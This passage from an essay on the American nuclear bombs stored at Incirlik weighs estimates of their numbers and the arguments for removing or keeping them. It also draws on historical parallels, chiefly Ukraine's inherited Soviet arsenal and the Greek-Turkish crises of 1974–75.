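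The evidence against full removal is strong. In 2019, the officials in Sanger's report were planning to evacuate the bombs, which rumours claimed had been removed in 2016. Sources in the US Air Force's European command told the journalist William Arkin that the bombs were still there. In September 2019, the Air Force's second-highest officer, General Stephen Wilson, toured one of the shelters in the nuclear area and met the security forces there. *The changing nuclear landscape in Europe* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) cites a July 2023 visit by officials from the European command's nuclear deterrence office to discuss the base's nuclear "surety mission".

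### From 50 to between 20 and 30

Some of the bombs remain at Incirlik, but probably fewer than before. In October 2019, Kristensen still estimated that there were about 50, a third of his estimate of 150 for all of Europe. His team estimated about 20 at Incirlik in 2021 and 20 to 30, all B61-12s, in December 2025.

The latest estimate is the same. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, March 2026) gives 20 to 30 bombs for Incirlik and about 100 for Europe. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute yearbook, gives 100 to 120 for Europe and still lists Turkey as a host. The same researchers produce both, so the yearbook is not an independent check.

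Estimates of the number of bombs fell at other European bases too, so the coup attempt does not seem to explain the whole fall at Incirlik. Outside Turkey, the total went from about 100 in 2019 to between 70 and 80 in the March 2026 figures, a drop of 20 to 30 per cent. At Incirlik the drop was 40 to 60 per cent. It seems that either the US removed bombs across Europe or researchers lowered their estimates, and that the change was proportionally larger in Turkey.

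Kristensen and colleagues attribute the decline across Europe since 2009 partly to reduced storage capacity at Incirlik and at Aviano in Italy. They cite Kristensen's 2015 article on the new security fences, which predates the coup attempt. But reduced capacity cannot fully explain the change at Incirlik, because the 21 vaults inside the fence can hold 84 bombs, and Kristensen kept estimating 50 there for four years after the fence went up.

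A change in the researchers' assumptions could explain much of the drop in the estimate. Kristensen's older figure assumed about two bombs in each vault. By 2025 his team thought the vaults at Kleine Brogel in Belgium normally held one or two. An average of 1 to 1.5 in each of Incirlik's 21 vaults would give 21 to 32 bombs, close to the new range. The team does not say it calculated the figure this way, and it also relies on private conversations with officials, who may have told it about a real withdrawal.

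The team's estimates of the whole American arsenal have been very accurate. In 2024 the US government disclosed that it had held 3,748 warheads in September 2023, only 40 more than the team had estimated. But that error, about 1 per cent of the stockpile, is larger than the whole current estimate for Incirlik. Nobody outside government can tell whether the Air Force removed 20 or 30 bombs after the coup attempt, removed them earlier, or never had as many as 50 there in 2016.

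Estimates differ on how many shelters at Incirlik originally had vaults. Kristensen wrote in 2019 that 25 did, while his team's December 2025 article gives 33 without explaining the change. The discrepancy matters less because both versions put 21 shelters inside the 2015 perimeter, and the team believes those are the ones in use.

The arrival of the B61-12 is better evidence about the hostage argument than any of these totals. In 2019 Kristensen warned that accepting the new bomb at Incirlik would amount to recommitting to Turkey, and The War Zone wrote that it was unfortunate Washington had not used the upgrade as cover for a quiet withdrawal. In January 2025 the head of the US agency that builds the bombs announced that the B61-12 was "fully forward deployed". Kristensen and Korda take this to mean that the older bombs in Europe had gone back to the United States.

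If they are right, and if Incirlik was included, American aircraft had by then flown all the older bombs out of Turkey, and the Turkish government had let them go. It may have agreed only because replacements were coming, so the exchange does not prove it would have allowed a permanent withdrawal. But Washington did get the opportunity that The War Zone thought it had missed, and used it to bring in new bombs.

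## The case for keeping the bombs in Turkey

People who want the bombs to stay at Incirlik argue that removing them would damage Turkey's trust in its allies and make other countries less willing to host American bombs. Some add that Turkey might then build its own. Supporters of keeping the bombs at Incirlik seldom claim that NATO needs them there to fight a war.

NATO officials usually defend keeping the bombs in Europe as a whole, since the alliance does not name the host countries. In 2010, when several governments wanted the bombs removed, Secretary-General Anders Fogh Rasmussen said that NATO needed "a credible, effective and safely managed deterrent" in a world with nuclear weapons (quoted in Kibaroglu, *Reassessing the Role of U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Turkey*).

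Ali Alkis, a Turkish researcher with a fellowship at the NATO Defense College, makes the fullest recent argument about Turkey itself in *Türkiye, NATO and Extended Deterrence*. He expects Turkey to take the bombs' removal as "a vote of no-confidence". Other host countries might then doubt their own guarantees, which he calls "cascading decoupling". Russia or Iran might see a "geopolitical retreat" and test NATO's resolve. He attributes this last fear to unnamed "strategic planners".

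A month after the coup attempt, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, also called staying at Incirlik clearly the best outcome, partly because Europe still needed American nuclear deterrence (FDD, 2016). But it described alternative bases as well, hoping that Turkish officials would see what they stood to lose.

### The wedding ring

One objection is that most NATO members host no American bombs and trust the alliance anyway. Mustafa Kibaroglu, a Turkish arms control scholar, made this point in 2010, when only five of the 25 members without their own nuclear weapons hosted American ones.

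*The Nuclear Bargain* (Stein and Gören 2014) quotes Elaine Bunn, an American specialist in nuclear policy, who compared the bombs to a wedding ring. Many devoted couples never wear rings, and some people who wear them are not very committed. But taking a ring off after years of wearing it sends a message that never having worn one does not. On this view, Norway's contentment without bombs reveals little about how Turkey would react to losing them.

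The United States has removed nuclear weapons from Turkey against Turkey's wishes before. In 1961 it began deploying 15 Jupiter missiles there. Because the missiles were outdated and vulnerable, American officials offered to station a Polaris missile submarine in the Mediterranean instead, but Turkey refused. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States secretly agreed to withdraw the Jupiters in return for the removal of Soviet missiles from Cuba. It did not consult Turkey, and then tried to persuade the Turkish government to give up the missiles as if by its own choice. Stein and Gören write that Turkish diplomats "had been deceived", and that the deal left Turkey feeling that Washington would trade it away in a crisis.

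The Jupiter episode supports Bunn, because it shows that telling Turkey its weapons are obsolete doesn't make it content to lose them. But Turkey stayed in NATO afterwards, and much of its resentment came from the secrecy, which a future removal could avoid. The episode was also an incomplete test, because other American nuclear weapons remained in Turkey.

Critics reply that the bombs do not hold the alliance together. Andreasen wrote in his *Los Angeles Times* article that "shared interests, not nuclear sharing" would keep Turkey and the United States together. A group of academics quoted in Proto Thema's *Removal of nukes at Incirlik might benefit both US, Turkey* (2017) thought it would reflect badly on NATO if its strength depended on a few outdated bombs.

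The events of 2019 support the critics. Turkey bought the S-400, a Russian air defence system, even though American bombs were at Incirlik, and the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme. Air University's *Holding the Southern Flank*, an article in a US Air Force journal, says the result degraded NATO's shared air defences. The bombs may have kept the quarrel from getting worse, but they did not prevent the most serious breach between the two countries in decades.

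### The other host countries

Turkish officials have long described hosting the bombs as a burden that allies should share. One Turkish diplomat told Kibaroglu in 2010 that all five host countries should keep their bombs for the foreseeable future. Alkis explains that Turkey has an interest in this because the more countries host bombs, the harder it is for an adversary or domestic opponents to single out one of them.

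In 2010 the foreign ministers of Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands, all host countries, signed a letter with Luxembourg and Norway asking NATO to discuss what it could do towards a world without nuclear weapons. Kibaroglu warned at the time that if those three hosts gave up their bombs, Turkey and Italy would be the only hosts left, and Turkey might then insist on sending back the bombs it hosted. Reif summarises a similar concern among supporters of keeping the bombs at Incirlik, who fear that removing them would set off "uncomfortable debates" in the other host countries.

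Replacing Turkey as a host would also be awkward. NATO's newer members in central and eastern Europe wanted nuclear sharing to continue but did not want to commit to hosting. In 1997 NATO told Russia that it had "no intention, no plan and no reason" to put nuclear weapons on new members' territory. Western Europe has empty vaults, but using them would require the host government's consent, and returning the bombs to the United States would leave fewer in Europe.

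Analysts disagree about how much removing the bombs would matter. Tom Plant, a nuclear specialist at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, said in RUSI's *U.S.-Turkey Tensions Raise Fears Over Future Of Nuclear Weapons Near Syria* (2019) that he could imagine NATO's planners "working overtime", but he thought the alliance might decide to tolerate the gap or move things around to fill it. Steven Pifer, a retired American diplomat, argued in Stanford FSI's *It's Time To Get U.S. Nukes Out Of Turkey* that bombs in four countries could deter attacks and reassure Europe just as well as bombs in five.

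Past withdrawals are the best evidence on whether one departure leads to others. The United States removed its nuclear weapons from Canada in 1984 and from Greece in 2001, and Kristensen reported in 2008 that it had also removed its bombs from Lakenheath in England. The remaining hosts kept theirs. Turkey did so even though Şükrü Elekdağ, the former ambassador who raised the subject in the Turkish parliament in 2006, cited Greece as a reason to question Turkey's role, which he found hard to explain to Muslim and Arab neighbours.

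These cases weaken the domino argument, though Greece is a better comparison than Britain, which has nuclear weapons of its own. Neither withdrawal came during a public quarrel with Washington, but one from Turkey probably would. An earlier, partial withdrawal from Turkey itself may be a closer precedent. Around 2005, the United States took home the 40 bombs meant for Turkish aircraft, apparently without a crisis. It left about 50 others behind, however, so Turkey still had the sign of American commitment that Bunn compares to a wedding ring.

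The domino argument has also weakened since 2010. Pifer noted in 2019 that European doubts about hosting had faded after Russia seized Crimea. According to the Federation of American Scientists, construction of a new security perimeter at Lakenheath, in Britain, has raised the question of whether American bombs are already back there. If they are, a country can agree to host bombs again after they have been removed, though Britain would find that easier than Turkey.

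### How July 2016 looked from Ankara

Most Western accounts of the coup attempt focus on the nuclear bombs at Incirlik, but the Turkish government cared more that tankers from the base had refuelled the jets that bombed its parliament.

To the Turkish government, the arrests, closures and power cut looked like ordinary precautions for regaining control of its own base. According to Erdoğan, the authorities also cut power at Turkey's other bases, none of which held American bombs. Any government that had just survived a coup attempt would have wanted to secure its airfields before dealing with the power cut's effects on foreign forces.

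Many Turks also suspected that Americans sympathised with the plotters. Gülen lived in Pennsylvania, Van had sought American protection, and Votel had worried publicly about the jailing of Turkish officers. None of this shows that Washington supported the coup, but a government that had almost fallen had little reason to assume that a powerful ally was innocent.

Turkey officially maintains that the base is its own. In March 2026, the Turkish armed forces described Incirlik as "a Turkish facility" where foreign forces operate only with Turkish "knowledge and approval", according to TRT World's *How Türkiye retains full control over Incirlik Air Base in Adana* (2026). Rear Admiral Zeki Aktürk, the defence ministry's spokesman, told reporters that the presence of American soldiers "does not make it a US base", according to Hispanatolia.

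Mesut Hakkı Caşın, a Turkish professor of international law, told TRT World that the same arrangement applies in Britain, Italy, Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands. Every host government could close its runways, so if that power alone made bombs hostages, all the American bombs in Europe would be hostages. Critics who call the Incirlik bombs hostages therefore have to argue that Turkey is less trustworthy or less stable than the other hosts.

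The coup attempt gives them some grounds for the second claim. Caşın insists that everything at the base is under Turkish command, but the Turkish government did not control the base for one night during the coup attempt. He also overstates Turkey's authority over the nuclear area, where Americans guard the bombs.

Turkey's conduct in an older dispute is more reassuring. When it retaliated against the American arms embargo in 1975, it stopped only "non-NATO" American military activity at Incirlik, according to TRT World. The bombs were part of a NATO arrangement, so the ban presumably didn't cover them. American officials still worried about them at the time, but Turkey seems to have distinguished between punishing the United States and leaving NATO.

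### What the bombs give Turkey

Aaron Stein, an American specialist on Turkey, argues in *Erdogan Doesn’t Want Nukes, He Wants to Blow Up the System* (2019) that what Turkey gains from the bombs is a place in NATO's nuclear exercises and in a smaller, elite group of members he calls "nuclear NATO". The bombs do not give Turkey the power to use a nuclear weapon.

Turkey's role in the nuclear mission had also shrunk. Turkey decertified its nuclear pilots in the mid-1990s, according to Stein, and its F-16s would now escort allied aircraft carrying the bombs. It then lost access to the F-35, the aircraft NATO had chosen for the B61-12, because it bought the S-400. Stein concluded that once the F-16s retire, Turkey will be unable to regain a role that gives it "some semblance of control" over the bombs on its soil. Alkis, who is less definite, thinks Turkish F-16s could still drop the B61-12,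 though perhaps without using its guided tail.

If the US removed the bombs, Turkey would keep much of its role in NATO's nuclear planning and exercises. Every NATO member except France sits in the Nuclear Planning Group, whether or not it hosts bombs. Countries without bombs also take part in Steadfast Noon, the annual nuclear exercise, which involves 13 or 14 allies and more than 60 aircraft. Turkish fighters could keep escorting other countries' jets. Turkey would mainly lose status and the physical sign of an American commitment.

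NATO would lose little militarily by removing the bombs, because Incirlik has no resident aircraft to carry them. Pifer points out it would be simpler to launch an armed American F-16 from Aviano in Italy. Turkish F-16s now fly from Incirlik, but nothing published suggests that they have a nuclear role there.

In *Nuclear Weapons in Turkey are Destabilizing*, an earlier article published the day the power came back in July 2016, Stein (2016) argued that the arrangement could even be dangerous. The article describes a hypothetical crisis with Russia in which the United States sends fighters to reassure Turkey. Moscow would see them arriving at a base full of nuclear bombs, might conclude that Washington was preparing to use the bombs, and might strike first. The United States had made a similar deployment after Turkey shot down a Russian jet in late 2015, when it sent Incirlik a dozen F-15s,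 a type of aircraft certified to carry the B61.

Russia did not attack, so that episode offers little support for the most frightening version of Stein's argument. But he has identified a real drawback of storing bombs without aircraft. The first step towards using the bombs at Incirlik is flying jets in, which looks the same as an ordinary show of support for Turkey. Aviano doesn't have this problem, because jets are there every day and their presence signals nothing unusual.

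Stein proposed moving the bombs to European bases that already had suitable aircraft and offering Turkey missile defences in return. This would address much of the case for keeping the bombs in Turkey, because Turkey would get a visible American commitment that it could use.

But by 2019, he doubted that Turkey's leaders were mainly worried about American protection. If they were, he wrote, Washington could reassure them by sending more nuclear-capable jets or bringing Turkey back into the nuclear mission. He thought Erdoğan wanted a different place for Turkey in the world, which more bombs or aircraft could not provide.

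### Would Turkey build its own?

Some defenders of the deployment believe it helps keep Turkey from acquiring nuclear weapons. Kibaroglu heard this from Turkish security experts who disliked the bombs in principle but feared that without them, Turkey would have to respond to an Iranian bomb with one of its own.

Turkey has wanted more control over nuclear weapons than Washington would allow. In 1967 its defence minister, Ahmet Topaloğlu, asked NATO for nuclear mines to block the mountain passes on the Soviet border. He wanted the Turkish army to have advance permission to set them off if a division-sized force invaded, because approval might take too long. Stein and Gören report that a plan completed in January 1968 called for 72 mines. The United States never deployed them in Turkey. During negotiations over the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Turkey asked whether the treaty would rule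 out such advance permission. It signed the treaty in 1969 but did not ratify it for a decade.

The presence of American nuclear weapons in Turkey did not end American fears that Turkey would seek its own. In a secret memorandum from 1966, seven years after the weapons arrived, Clarence Wendel, the minerals attaché at the American embassy in Ankara, raised the possibility that Turkey was preparing to do so (cited in Tol, 2026, *Turkey’s Nuclear Ambitions in the Post-Iran War Environment*).

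Erdoğan revived them on 4 September 2019, in a speech in Sivas. He complained that some countries had nuclear missiles while the West insisted that Turkey could not have them. "This, I cannot accept," he said. He also said that nuclear weapons made Israel "untouchable".

Pifer took this to mean that Erdoğan wanted the bomb, and treated it as another reason to remove the American bombs. Stein read the speech as a complaint about Turkey's standing and thought there was no decision to build anything behind it. The practical obstacles supported Stein's interpretation. INSS (2019), an Israeli research institute, described Turkey's nuclear infrastructure as negligible. Hibbs (2019), in *Scratching Erdogan’s Nuclear Itch*, thought a weapons programme unlikely and noted that Turkey was expanding its civilian nuclear industry with Russia, which would let Moscow see the work.

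On 9 February 2026, Turkey's foreign minister, Hakan Fidan, told CNN Türk that if Iran obtained nuclear weapons, other countries would try to do the same, and "we might inevitably have to join the same race" (The National, *Turkish foreign minister dismisses fears of US-Iran war*, 2026). He would not say whether Turkey should have the bomb. *Turkey and nuclear weapons* (2026), by the Polish research institute OSW, reports that commentators in Turkey saw this as deliberate ambiguity, through which Turkey could warn others about its red lines without announcing a programme. It also mentions growing doubts among American allies about Washington's guarantees.

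Those doubts are the best reason to link the bombs at Incirlik to a Turkish bomb. If Turkish leaders already feared that the United States would not defend them, removing the bombs could confirm that fear. But Fidan named an Iranian bomb as the trigger, and both he and Erdoğan spoke while American bombs were still in Turkey. The American bombs evidently do not stop Turkish leaders from publicly considering a bomb of their own. It is unknown whether they discourage anyone from acting on the idea.

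After Erdoğan threatened to expel the Americans from Incirlik in response to sanctions, Stratfor, a private intelligence company, argued that the most serious consequence of an expulsion could be a Turkish nuclear programme. That is plausible, but a government that expelled the Americans would already have decided it could manage without them. The argument therefore applies less to a removal of the bombs that Washington negotiated with Turkey and paired with other protection.

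The deployment may also encourage proliferation elsewhere. Kibaroglu warned that Iranian leaders could use the bombs in Turkey to justify their own nuclear work, which would bring closer the situation Turkey fears most. He wanted NATO members to agree to withdraw the bombs from Europe, which he thought would help Turkey's relations with its non-European neighbours without weakening the alliance's deterrent.

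### The Iran war and the Ankara summit

The 2026 US-Israeli war against Iran tested the protection Turkey gets from NATO. NATO defences shot down four Iranian ballistic missiles heading for Turkey or over its territory, on 4, 9, 13 and 30 March. Debris from the first interception fell in Hatay province, next to Adana, and the second took place over Gaziantep. L'Orient Today's *Turkey says NATO defenses intercepted third missile from Iran* (2026) reports that people near Incirlik heard an explosion that shook windows on the night of the third interception. Nobody was hurt. Turkey did not disclose the third missile's target, and Iran denied deliberately aiming at Turkey.

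The interceptions strengthened the case that Turkey and NATO still need each other. Turkey had lost access to the F-35 by buying Russian S-400s, yet it left them unused because, its defence ministry said, NATO's defences were quicker and more effective. The alliance also sent additional Patriot batteries to southern Turkey. Stein's 2019 account of a leadership that placed less and less value on the West now looks too bleak, at least for a month when missiles were arriving.

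But the protection came from radars and interceptors, which Stein had recommended in 2016. The bombs played no visible part. They may have deterred something worse, though American submarines and bombers could have done that without any bombs in Turkey. The war also showed again how much a host's permission matters. Turkey did not want to join the war, and it says the United States did not use Incirlik for its air attacks on Iran.

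Events in the summer of 2026 made removing the bombs harder to justify politically. In June, the United States announced it would offer NATO fewer aircraft and warships in a crisis, and the alliance's top officer began to consider other plans for defending Europe, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *NATO weighs options to defend Europe as US plans to cut forces*. A few days later, NATO agreed to modernise its nuclear capabilities and strengthen nuclear planning, as Cumhuriyet's *NATO nükleer planını yeniliyor* (2026) reported. On 7 July, President Trump arrived in Ankara for the NATO summit, where the alliance was announcing billions of dollars in arms deals partly to please him, according to WPLG's *NATO unveils billions in arms deals to prove its firepower* (2026).

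Withdrawing the bombs that summer would have embarrassed the summit's host and looked like another American retreat from Europe. This is the strongest form of the argument from timing, and it is where Alkis's fear of a "vote of no-confidence" is most convincing. But the same argument could have been made in 2016, when Turkey had just survived a coup attempt, and in 2019, when the two governments were quarrelling over Syria. Kristensen's complaint that Washington had missed its chance in calmer years applies whenever bad timing is the reason for keeping the bombs in place.

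Douglas Macgregor, a retired US Army colonel and former Pentagon adviser, still wants the bombs removed. In Yakın Doğu Haber's *ABD'li albaydan Trump'a Türkiye'deki nükleer silahlar için tavsiye* (2026), published in August, he said he had advised Trump to remove them because the United States no longer needed them, though he did not consider their presence an urgent crisis. He also claimed that Turkish officers had told the Americans in 2011 that Turkey could turn to Pakistan if it ever needed nuclear weapons. Nobody has confirmed this, but if it is true, it undermines the idea that the bombs at Incirlik kept Turkey from seeking its own.

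## Other cases in which one state held the codes and another the ground

The disagreement over Incirlik is about whether a host government would try to take another country's nuclear weapons, whether the locks could withstand a host that had months rather than hours to work on them, and whether the owner could remove its weapons without the host's consent.

The 2016 coup attempt is not enough to answer any of these questions, because it failed overnight, nobody seems to have approached the vaults, and nothing published shows that Washington asked to fly the bombs out. But other countries have been in a similar position for much longer.

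| Case | Who held the codes | Who guarded the weapons | What became of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, 1960 coup | Nobody, as the weapons had no coded locks yet | United States, poorly at some sites | Stayed in Turkey |
| Greece, 1974 | United States | United States | Stayed until 2001 |
| Turkey, 1974–75 | United States | A small American guard, with Turkey responsible for general security | Stayed in Turkey |
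| Ukraine, 1991–96 | Russia | Ukraine, by 1993 at the latest | Went to Russia in return for compensation |

Ukraine is the most useful case, because the host there had far more control over the weapons than Turkey has ever had at Incirlik.

### The arsenal Ukraine inherited

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, its long-range nuclear weapons were in four new countries: Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. The last Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, passed the launch codes to Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin. *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer 2011), a history by an American diplomat who took part in the later negotiations, lists 176 intercontinental missiles in Ukrainian silos and 44 bombers at Ukrainian air bases. Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads, more than Britain, France and China combined, and some 2,500 tactical warheads for shorter-range weapons.

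In July 1990, four years after the Chornobyl nuclear disaster, Ukraine's parliament declared that the republic would not accept, produce or buy nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *Ukraine's Nuclear Predicament and the Nonproliferation Regime*, Ukraine also asked to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a country without such weapons. Moscow blocked the request because it thought membership would encourage Soviet republics to break away.

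The new states agreed in December 1991 to keep the weapons under a joint command. The Russian president could decide to use them only if the other three leaders agreed. Ukraine also promised to give up the tactical weapons by July 1992.

Those weapons left quickly, although the Ukrainian president, Leonid Kravchuk, stopped the shipments in March 1992 because he had no guarantee that Russia was dismantling the warheads. The shipments resumed within about a month. On a visit to Washington that May, he told reporters that about half the weapons had gone. The next day he said they had all gone, except those belonging to the Black Sea Fleet, whose ownership was in dispute. Pifer thinks either Kravchuk's defence ministry had not told him or the Russians had removed the weapons without keeping Ukrainian officials informed.

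Moscow had agreed to let Ukrainians monitor the dismantling. According to a Ukrainian account carried by the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, the Russians showed the observers a building but did not let them in.

### What Kyiv controlled

The strategic weapons took four more years to remove. In April 1992, Ukraine's defence ministry began to claim "administrative control" of them, which it gained mainly by taking charge of the people who looked after them. Former Soviet personnel in Ukraine could swear an oath to Ukraine, leave the military or go to Russia. The missile officers and troops who took the oath joined the Ukrainian armed forces and stayed at their posts.

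The missile crews in Ukraine operated and maintained the missiles day to day, but some of their planning still came from the Russian missile command. Both governments said that neither could launch the missiles alone. A launch needed orders from both Russian headquarters and the Ukrainian president, so Kyiv could block a launch but could not carry one out by itself.

American officials did not learn until the autumn of 1993 that Ukrainians had sole physical control of the bunkers' spare missile warheads and cruise missile warheads. They had assumed that Russian troops guarded the bunkers and Ukrainians formed an outer layer of security, an arrangement much like the one at Incirlik. When the Americans mentioned this in passing, Ukrainian officials asked why they would think that, since the only Russian forces in Ukraine belonged to the Black Sea Fleet.

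The Russians confirmed this and did not seem very worried. Their officers had served with the Ukrainian guards in the Soviet missile forces and trusted them to behave responsibly. But the Russians had also removed the firing devices from the warheads in the bunkers, which suggests that Moscow did not want to rely entirely on codes or old friendships. Removing the devices is a stronger safeguard than a code alone, because anyone who wants to use a warhead has to replace the missing part.

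### Twelve to eighteen months

Estimates of how quickly Ukraine could have taken full control are rough. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate* (2023) reports that unnamed Western analysts thought Ukraine could break the Russian codes and gain complete operational control within 12 to 18 months. Harvard's Belfer Center says only that Ukraine lacked key parts of a nuclear weapons programme but could develop them "in a relatively short time". Russian officials regularly claimed that Ukraine was already trying to become able to launch on its own. American officials believed Ukraine might have the technical skill but thought the Russians were exaggerating.

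The 12-to-18-month estimate is second-hand but plausible for a country with Ukraine's missile industry. Ukrainian factories had built the SS-24, the more modern of the two missile types in the country. If the estimate is right, the lack of codes was not what kept Ukraine from becoming a nuclear power, because it had the strategic warheads for more than four years.

The Ukrainian government briefly considered keeping the nuclear weapons on its territory. Shortly after independence, senior missile officers spent a day going through the requirements with officials from the foreign and defence ministries. Ukraine would have needed more than a system for launching the missiles. The warheads needed delicate handling and lasted no more than 10 to 15 years. They contained tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts the explosion but decays and needs replacing. Ukraine had no test site and no data from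 Soviet tests, so it could not be sure that ageing warheads would work. Many of the warheads and missiles would reach the end of their service life by the close of the 1990s.

The cost would have been billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions, and the economy was shrinking fast. Officials also couldn't see how the weapons would help with the political pressure they expected from Moscow, while keeping them would certainly damage relations with the United States and Europe. The government kept this review quiet, possibly because admitting that it did not really want the weapons would have weakened its negotiating position.

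Ukraine also depended on Russia for maintenance. Russian factories had built the SS-19s, which made up 130 of the 176 missiles, and still serviced them. Russia's own forces had missiles from Ukrainian factories, so each country needed the other's engineers.

International law also made it harder to keep the weapons. Budjeryn (2022) argues that the non-proliferation treaty, and the idea it established of who may legitimately have nuclear weapons, contributed more to disarmament in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan than most people recognise. The negotiations offer some support for this. Some Ukrainian ministers wanted their country to count as a temporary nuclear state. Russian diplomats replied that the treaty had no such category, and that a country that owned nuclear weapons could not join as a non-nuclear state.

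### Warheads for fuel and promises

Many Ukrainians opposed giving up the weapons. A 1993 poll quoted by Euromaidan Press found that 45.3 per cent wanted nuclear status and 35 per cent wanted disarmament. In April that year, 162 of the 450 members of parliament signed a statement calling Ukraine a nuclear state. The Arms Control Association's *Ukraine, Nuclear Weapons, and Security Assurances at a Glance* describes Ukraine's 13 preconditions for ratifying START, the treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range weapons. In July, parliament voted 226 to 15 for a doctrine that claimed ownership of the weapons but promised not to use them.

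Sinovets and Budjeryn's *Interpreting the Bomb* questions whether other countries see nuclear weapons the way American strategists do. Some Ukrainians wanted a deterrent against Russia, but the government also treated the warheads as property. It wanted payment for the uranium in them, help with the cost of destroying the missiles, and recognition that Ukraine was an heir to the Soviet Union in its own right.

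Russia and Ukraine announced a bilateral deal at Massandra in Crimea in September 1993. It collapsed almost immediately, partly because one of Kravchuk's advisers had reportedly deleted the word "all" from a promise to transfer all the nuclear weapons. The United States then joined the talks. Some officials in Washington had thought that Ukrainian nuclear weapons might usefully restrain Russia, but James Baker, President George H. W. Bush's secretary of state, had insisted that only one nuclear power should emerge from the Soviet Union. The Clinton administration kept that policy.

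On 14 January 1994, Clinton, Yeltsin and Kravchuk signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow. Ukraine agreed to send all its strategic warheads to Russia, which would dismantle them and send back fuel rods containing an equivalent amount of uranium for Ukraine's nuclear power stations. The United States promised at least $175 million to help destroy the missiles, silos and bombers. The United States, Russia and Britain would give Ukraine security assurances once it had joined the non-proliferation treaty.

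The negotiators arranged for the warheads and the fuel to move at the same time. In the first ten months, Ukraine would hand over at least 200 warheads and Russia would deliver fuel rods containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium. Russia's atomic energy ministry was short of money, so the United States advanced it $60 million to get started.

The presidents made two promises in private letters. Kravchuk promised that the last warhead would leave Ukraine by 1 June 1996, but he did not want his parliament to know the date was so early. Yeltsin promised to compensate Ukraine for the tactical weapons it had given up in 1992, and kept this private so that other former Soviet republics would not ask for the same.

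American officials deliberately chose the word "assurance" because "guarantee" would have implied a commitment like the one the United States gives its NATO allies. Ukrainian and Russian use one word for both, so the American delegation stated for the record that it meant the weaker "assurance", and the other two delegations agreed.

The last warheads left Ukraine by 1 June 1996, as promised. The assurances that the three powers had signed in Budapest in December 1994 included a commitment to respect Ukraine's borders. Russia broke that commitment when it seized Crimea in 2014 and again when it launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. During the exchange, Ukraine could have stopped shipping warheads if the fuel had stopped arriving, but after June 1996 it had no warheads left to withhold.

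### Greece and Turkey in July 1974

The United States had nuclear weapons in both Greece and Turkey when the two NATO allies nearly went to war over Cyprus in 1974. On 15 July, the military government in Athens staged a coup on the island, and Turkey invaded five days later.

James Schlesinger, the American defence secretary, did not want to take chances with the junta in Athens or with Turkey, whose aims were unclear. When Turkish troops landed in Cyprus, he gave US European Command an order about aircraft in both countries and surface-to-air missiles in Greece, according to the official Department of Defense history *The Cyprus Crisis and Discord along NATO's Southern Flank*. Censors have blacked out what he ordered. It was most likely that American troops take the nuclear weapons off the aircraft and missiles and lock them up, since Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, assured the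 British foreign secretary that month that the weapons in both countries "had been secured".

There were reports that Turkey was not fully cooperating with American efforts, though it is unclear from the censored text what it was refusing to do. The Greek junta was more aggressive. It seized an American merchant ship towing ten barges of munitions and unloaded them in Greece, including three barges meant for Turkey. There is no sign that it tried to take the nuclear weapons, although it was desperate and preparing for a possible war.

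The junta collapsed within days. The new civilian government, angry that NATO had not stopped Turkey, withdrew Greek forces from the alliance's military command in August. But Greece stayed in the Nuclear Planning Group, and American nuclear weapons remained in the country for another 27 years.

### Turkey suspends American operations in 1975

The US Congress punished Turkey for the invasion of Cyprus by stopping military aid and sales in February 1975. On 24 July the House of Representatives voted 223 to 206 against easing the embargo. Turkey immediately cancelled its defence agreement with the United States, suspended operations at four major intelligence sites and a navigation station, and left Incirlik open only for NATO tasks.

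Daily life also became harder for the Americans. The State Department's *GOT Restrictions on US Military Activities* (1975), a cable from the US embassy in Ankara, mentions complaints about access, the movement of personnel and the supply of spare parts to communications sites. Ankara's airport had begun to demand landing fees from American military aircraft.

Two days after that cable, Schlesinger and General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, discussed the nuclear weapons with President Ford. The White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1975) is heavily censored, but it is the best record of American leaders thinking through a confrontation with a host government. Schlesinger said that the United States had only a small guard and that the host was responsible for general security. He said this shouldn't be a problem "unless Turkey decides to do something".

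Brown worried about how that guard might react. While Turkey was taking over American facilities, he said, "a couple of Turks wandered into these areas", by which he probably meant the nuclear storage sites. The instructions allowed the American captain or major in charge of such a site to start shooting if he could not reach his superiors. Brown wanted to change those instructions for anything short of an obvious raid.

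Schlesinger planned to treat an intrusion as a mistake and then get the weapons out. An accompanying draft cable to the American command would not require forcible resistance in some circumstances, but censors have removed the description of those circumstances. But Schlesinger also told Ford that the worst case would be leaving something, almost certainly the weapons, "in the hands of locals". Ford said he wanted at least 24 hours to think about it.

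This conversation complicates the argument that American guards would fight for the bombs at Incirlik. Pentagon policy today calls for any action necessary to recover a weapon, which is believable when the intruders are terrorists. But in 1975, when the possible intruder was an allied government, the president's advisers were looking for ways to keep American troops from opening fire.

Their fears did not come true. Brown told Ford that the Turks had so far "acted very responsibly", and the National Security Archive found that Turkey made no move against the weapons. But by August 1976 the suspension had deprived the United States of more than 80 per cent of the intelligence it used to get from sites in Turkey, and about 15 per cent of all its intelligence on Soviet missile tests.

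Congress eased the embargo in October 1975, but Turkey kept the sites closed. The next year Kissinger signed an agreement promising Turkey $1 billion over four years and giving Turkish base commanders a larger supervisory role. Congress did not ratify it before adjourning. Turkey restored American access only in 1978, when the embargo ended.

Schlesinger concluded that the Turks had learned, "erroneously or not, their blackmail power over U.S. facilities in Turkey". But Turkey had used that power at sites the United States needed to operate every day, such as listening stations, which are useless while closed. It may have left the nuclear weapons alone partly because a bomb in a vault can still deter an enemy, and partly because it wanted to stay in NATO.

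### The coups of 1960 and 1980

On 27 May 1960, a group of Turkish officers overthrew the government. American nuclear bombs had been in Turkey for 15 months, and warheads for Honest John rockets for about a year. The weapons had no coded locks. Congressional staff and NATO's commander later disagreed about whether he had almost evacuated the weapons.

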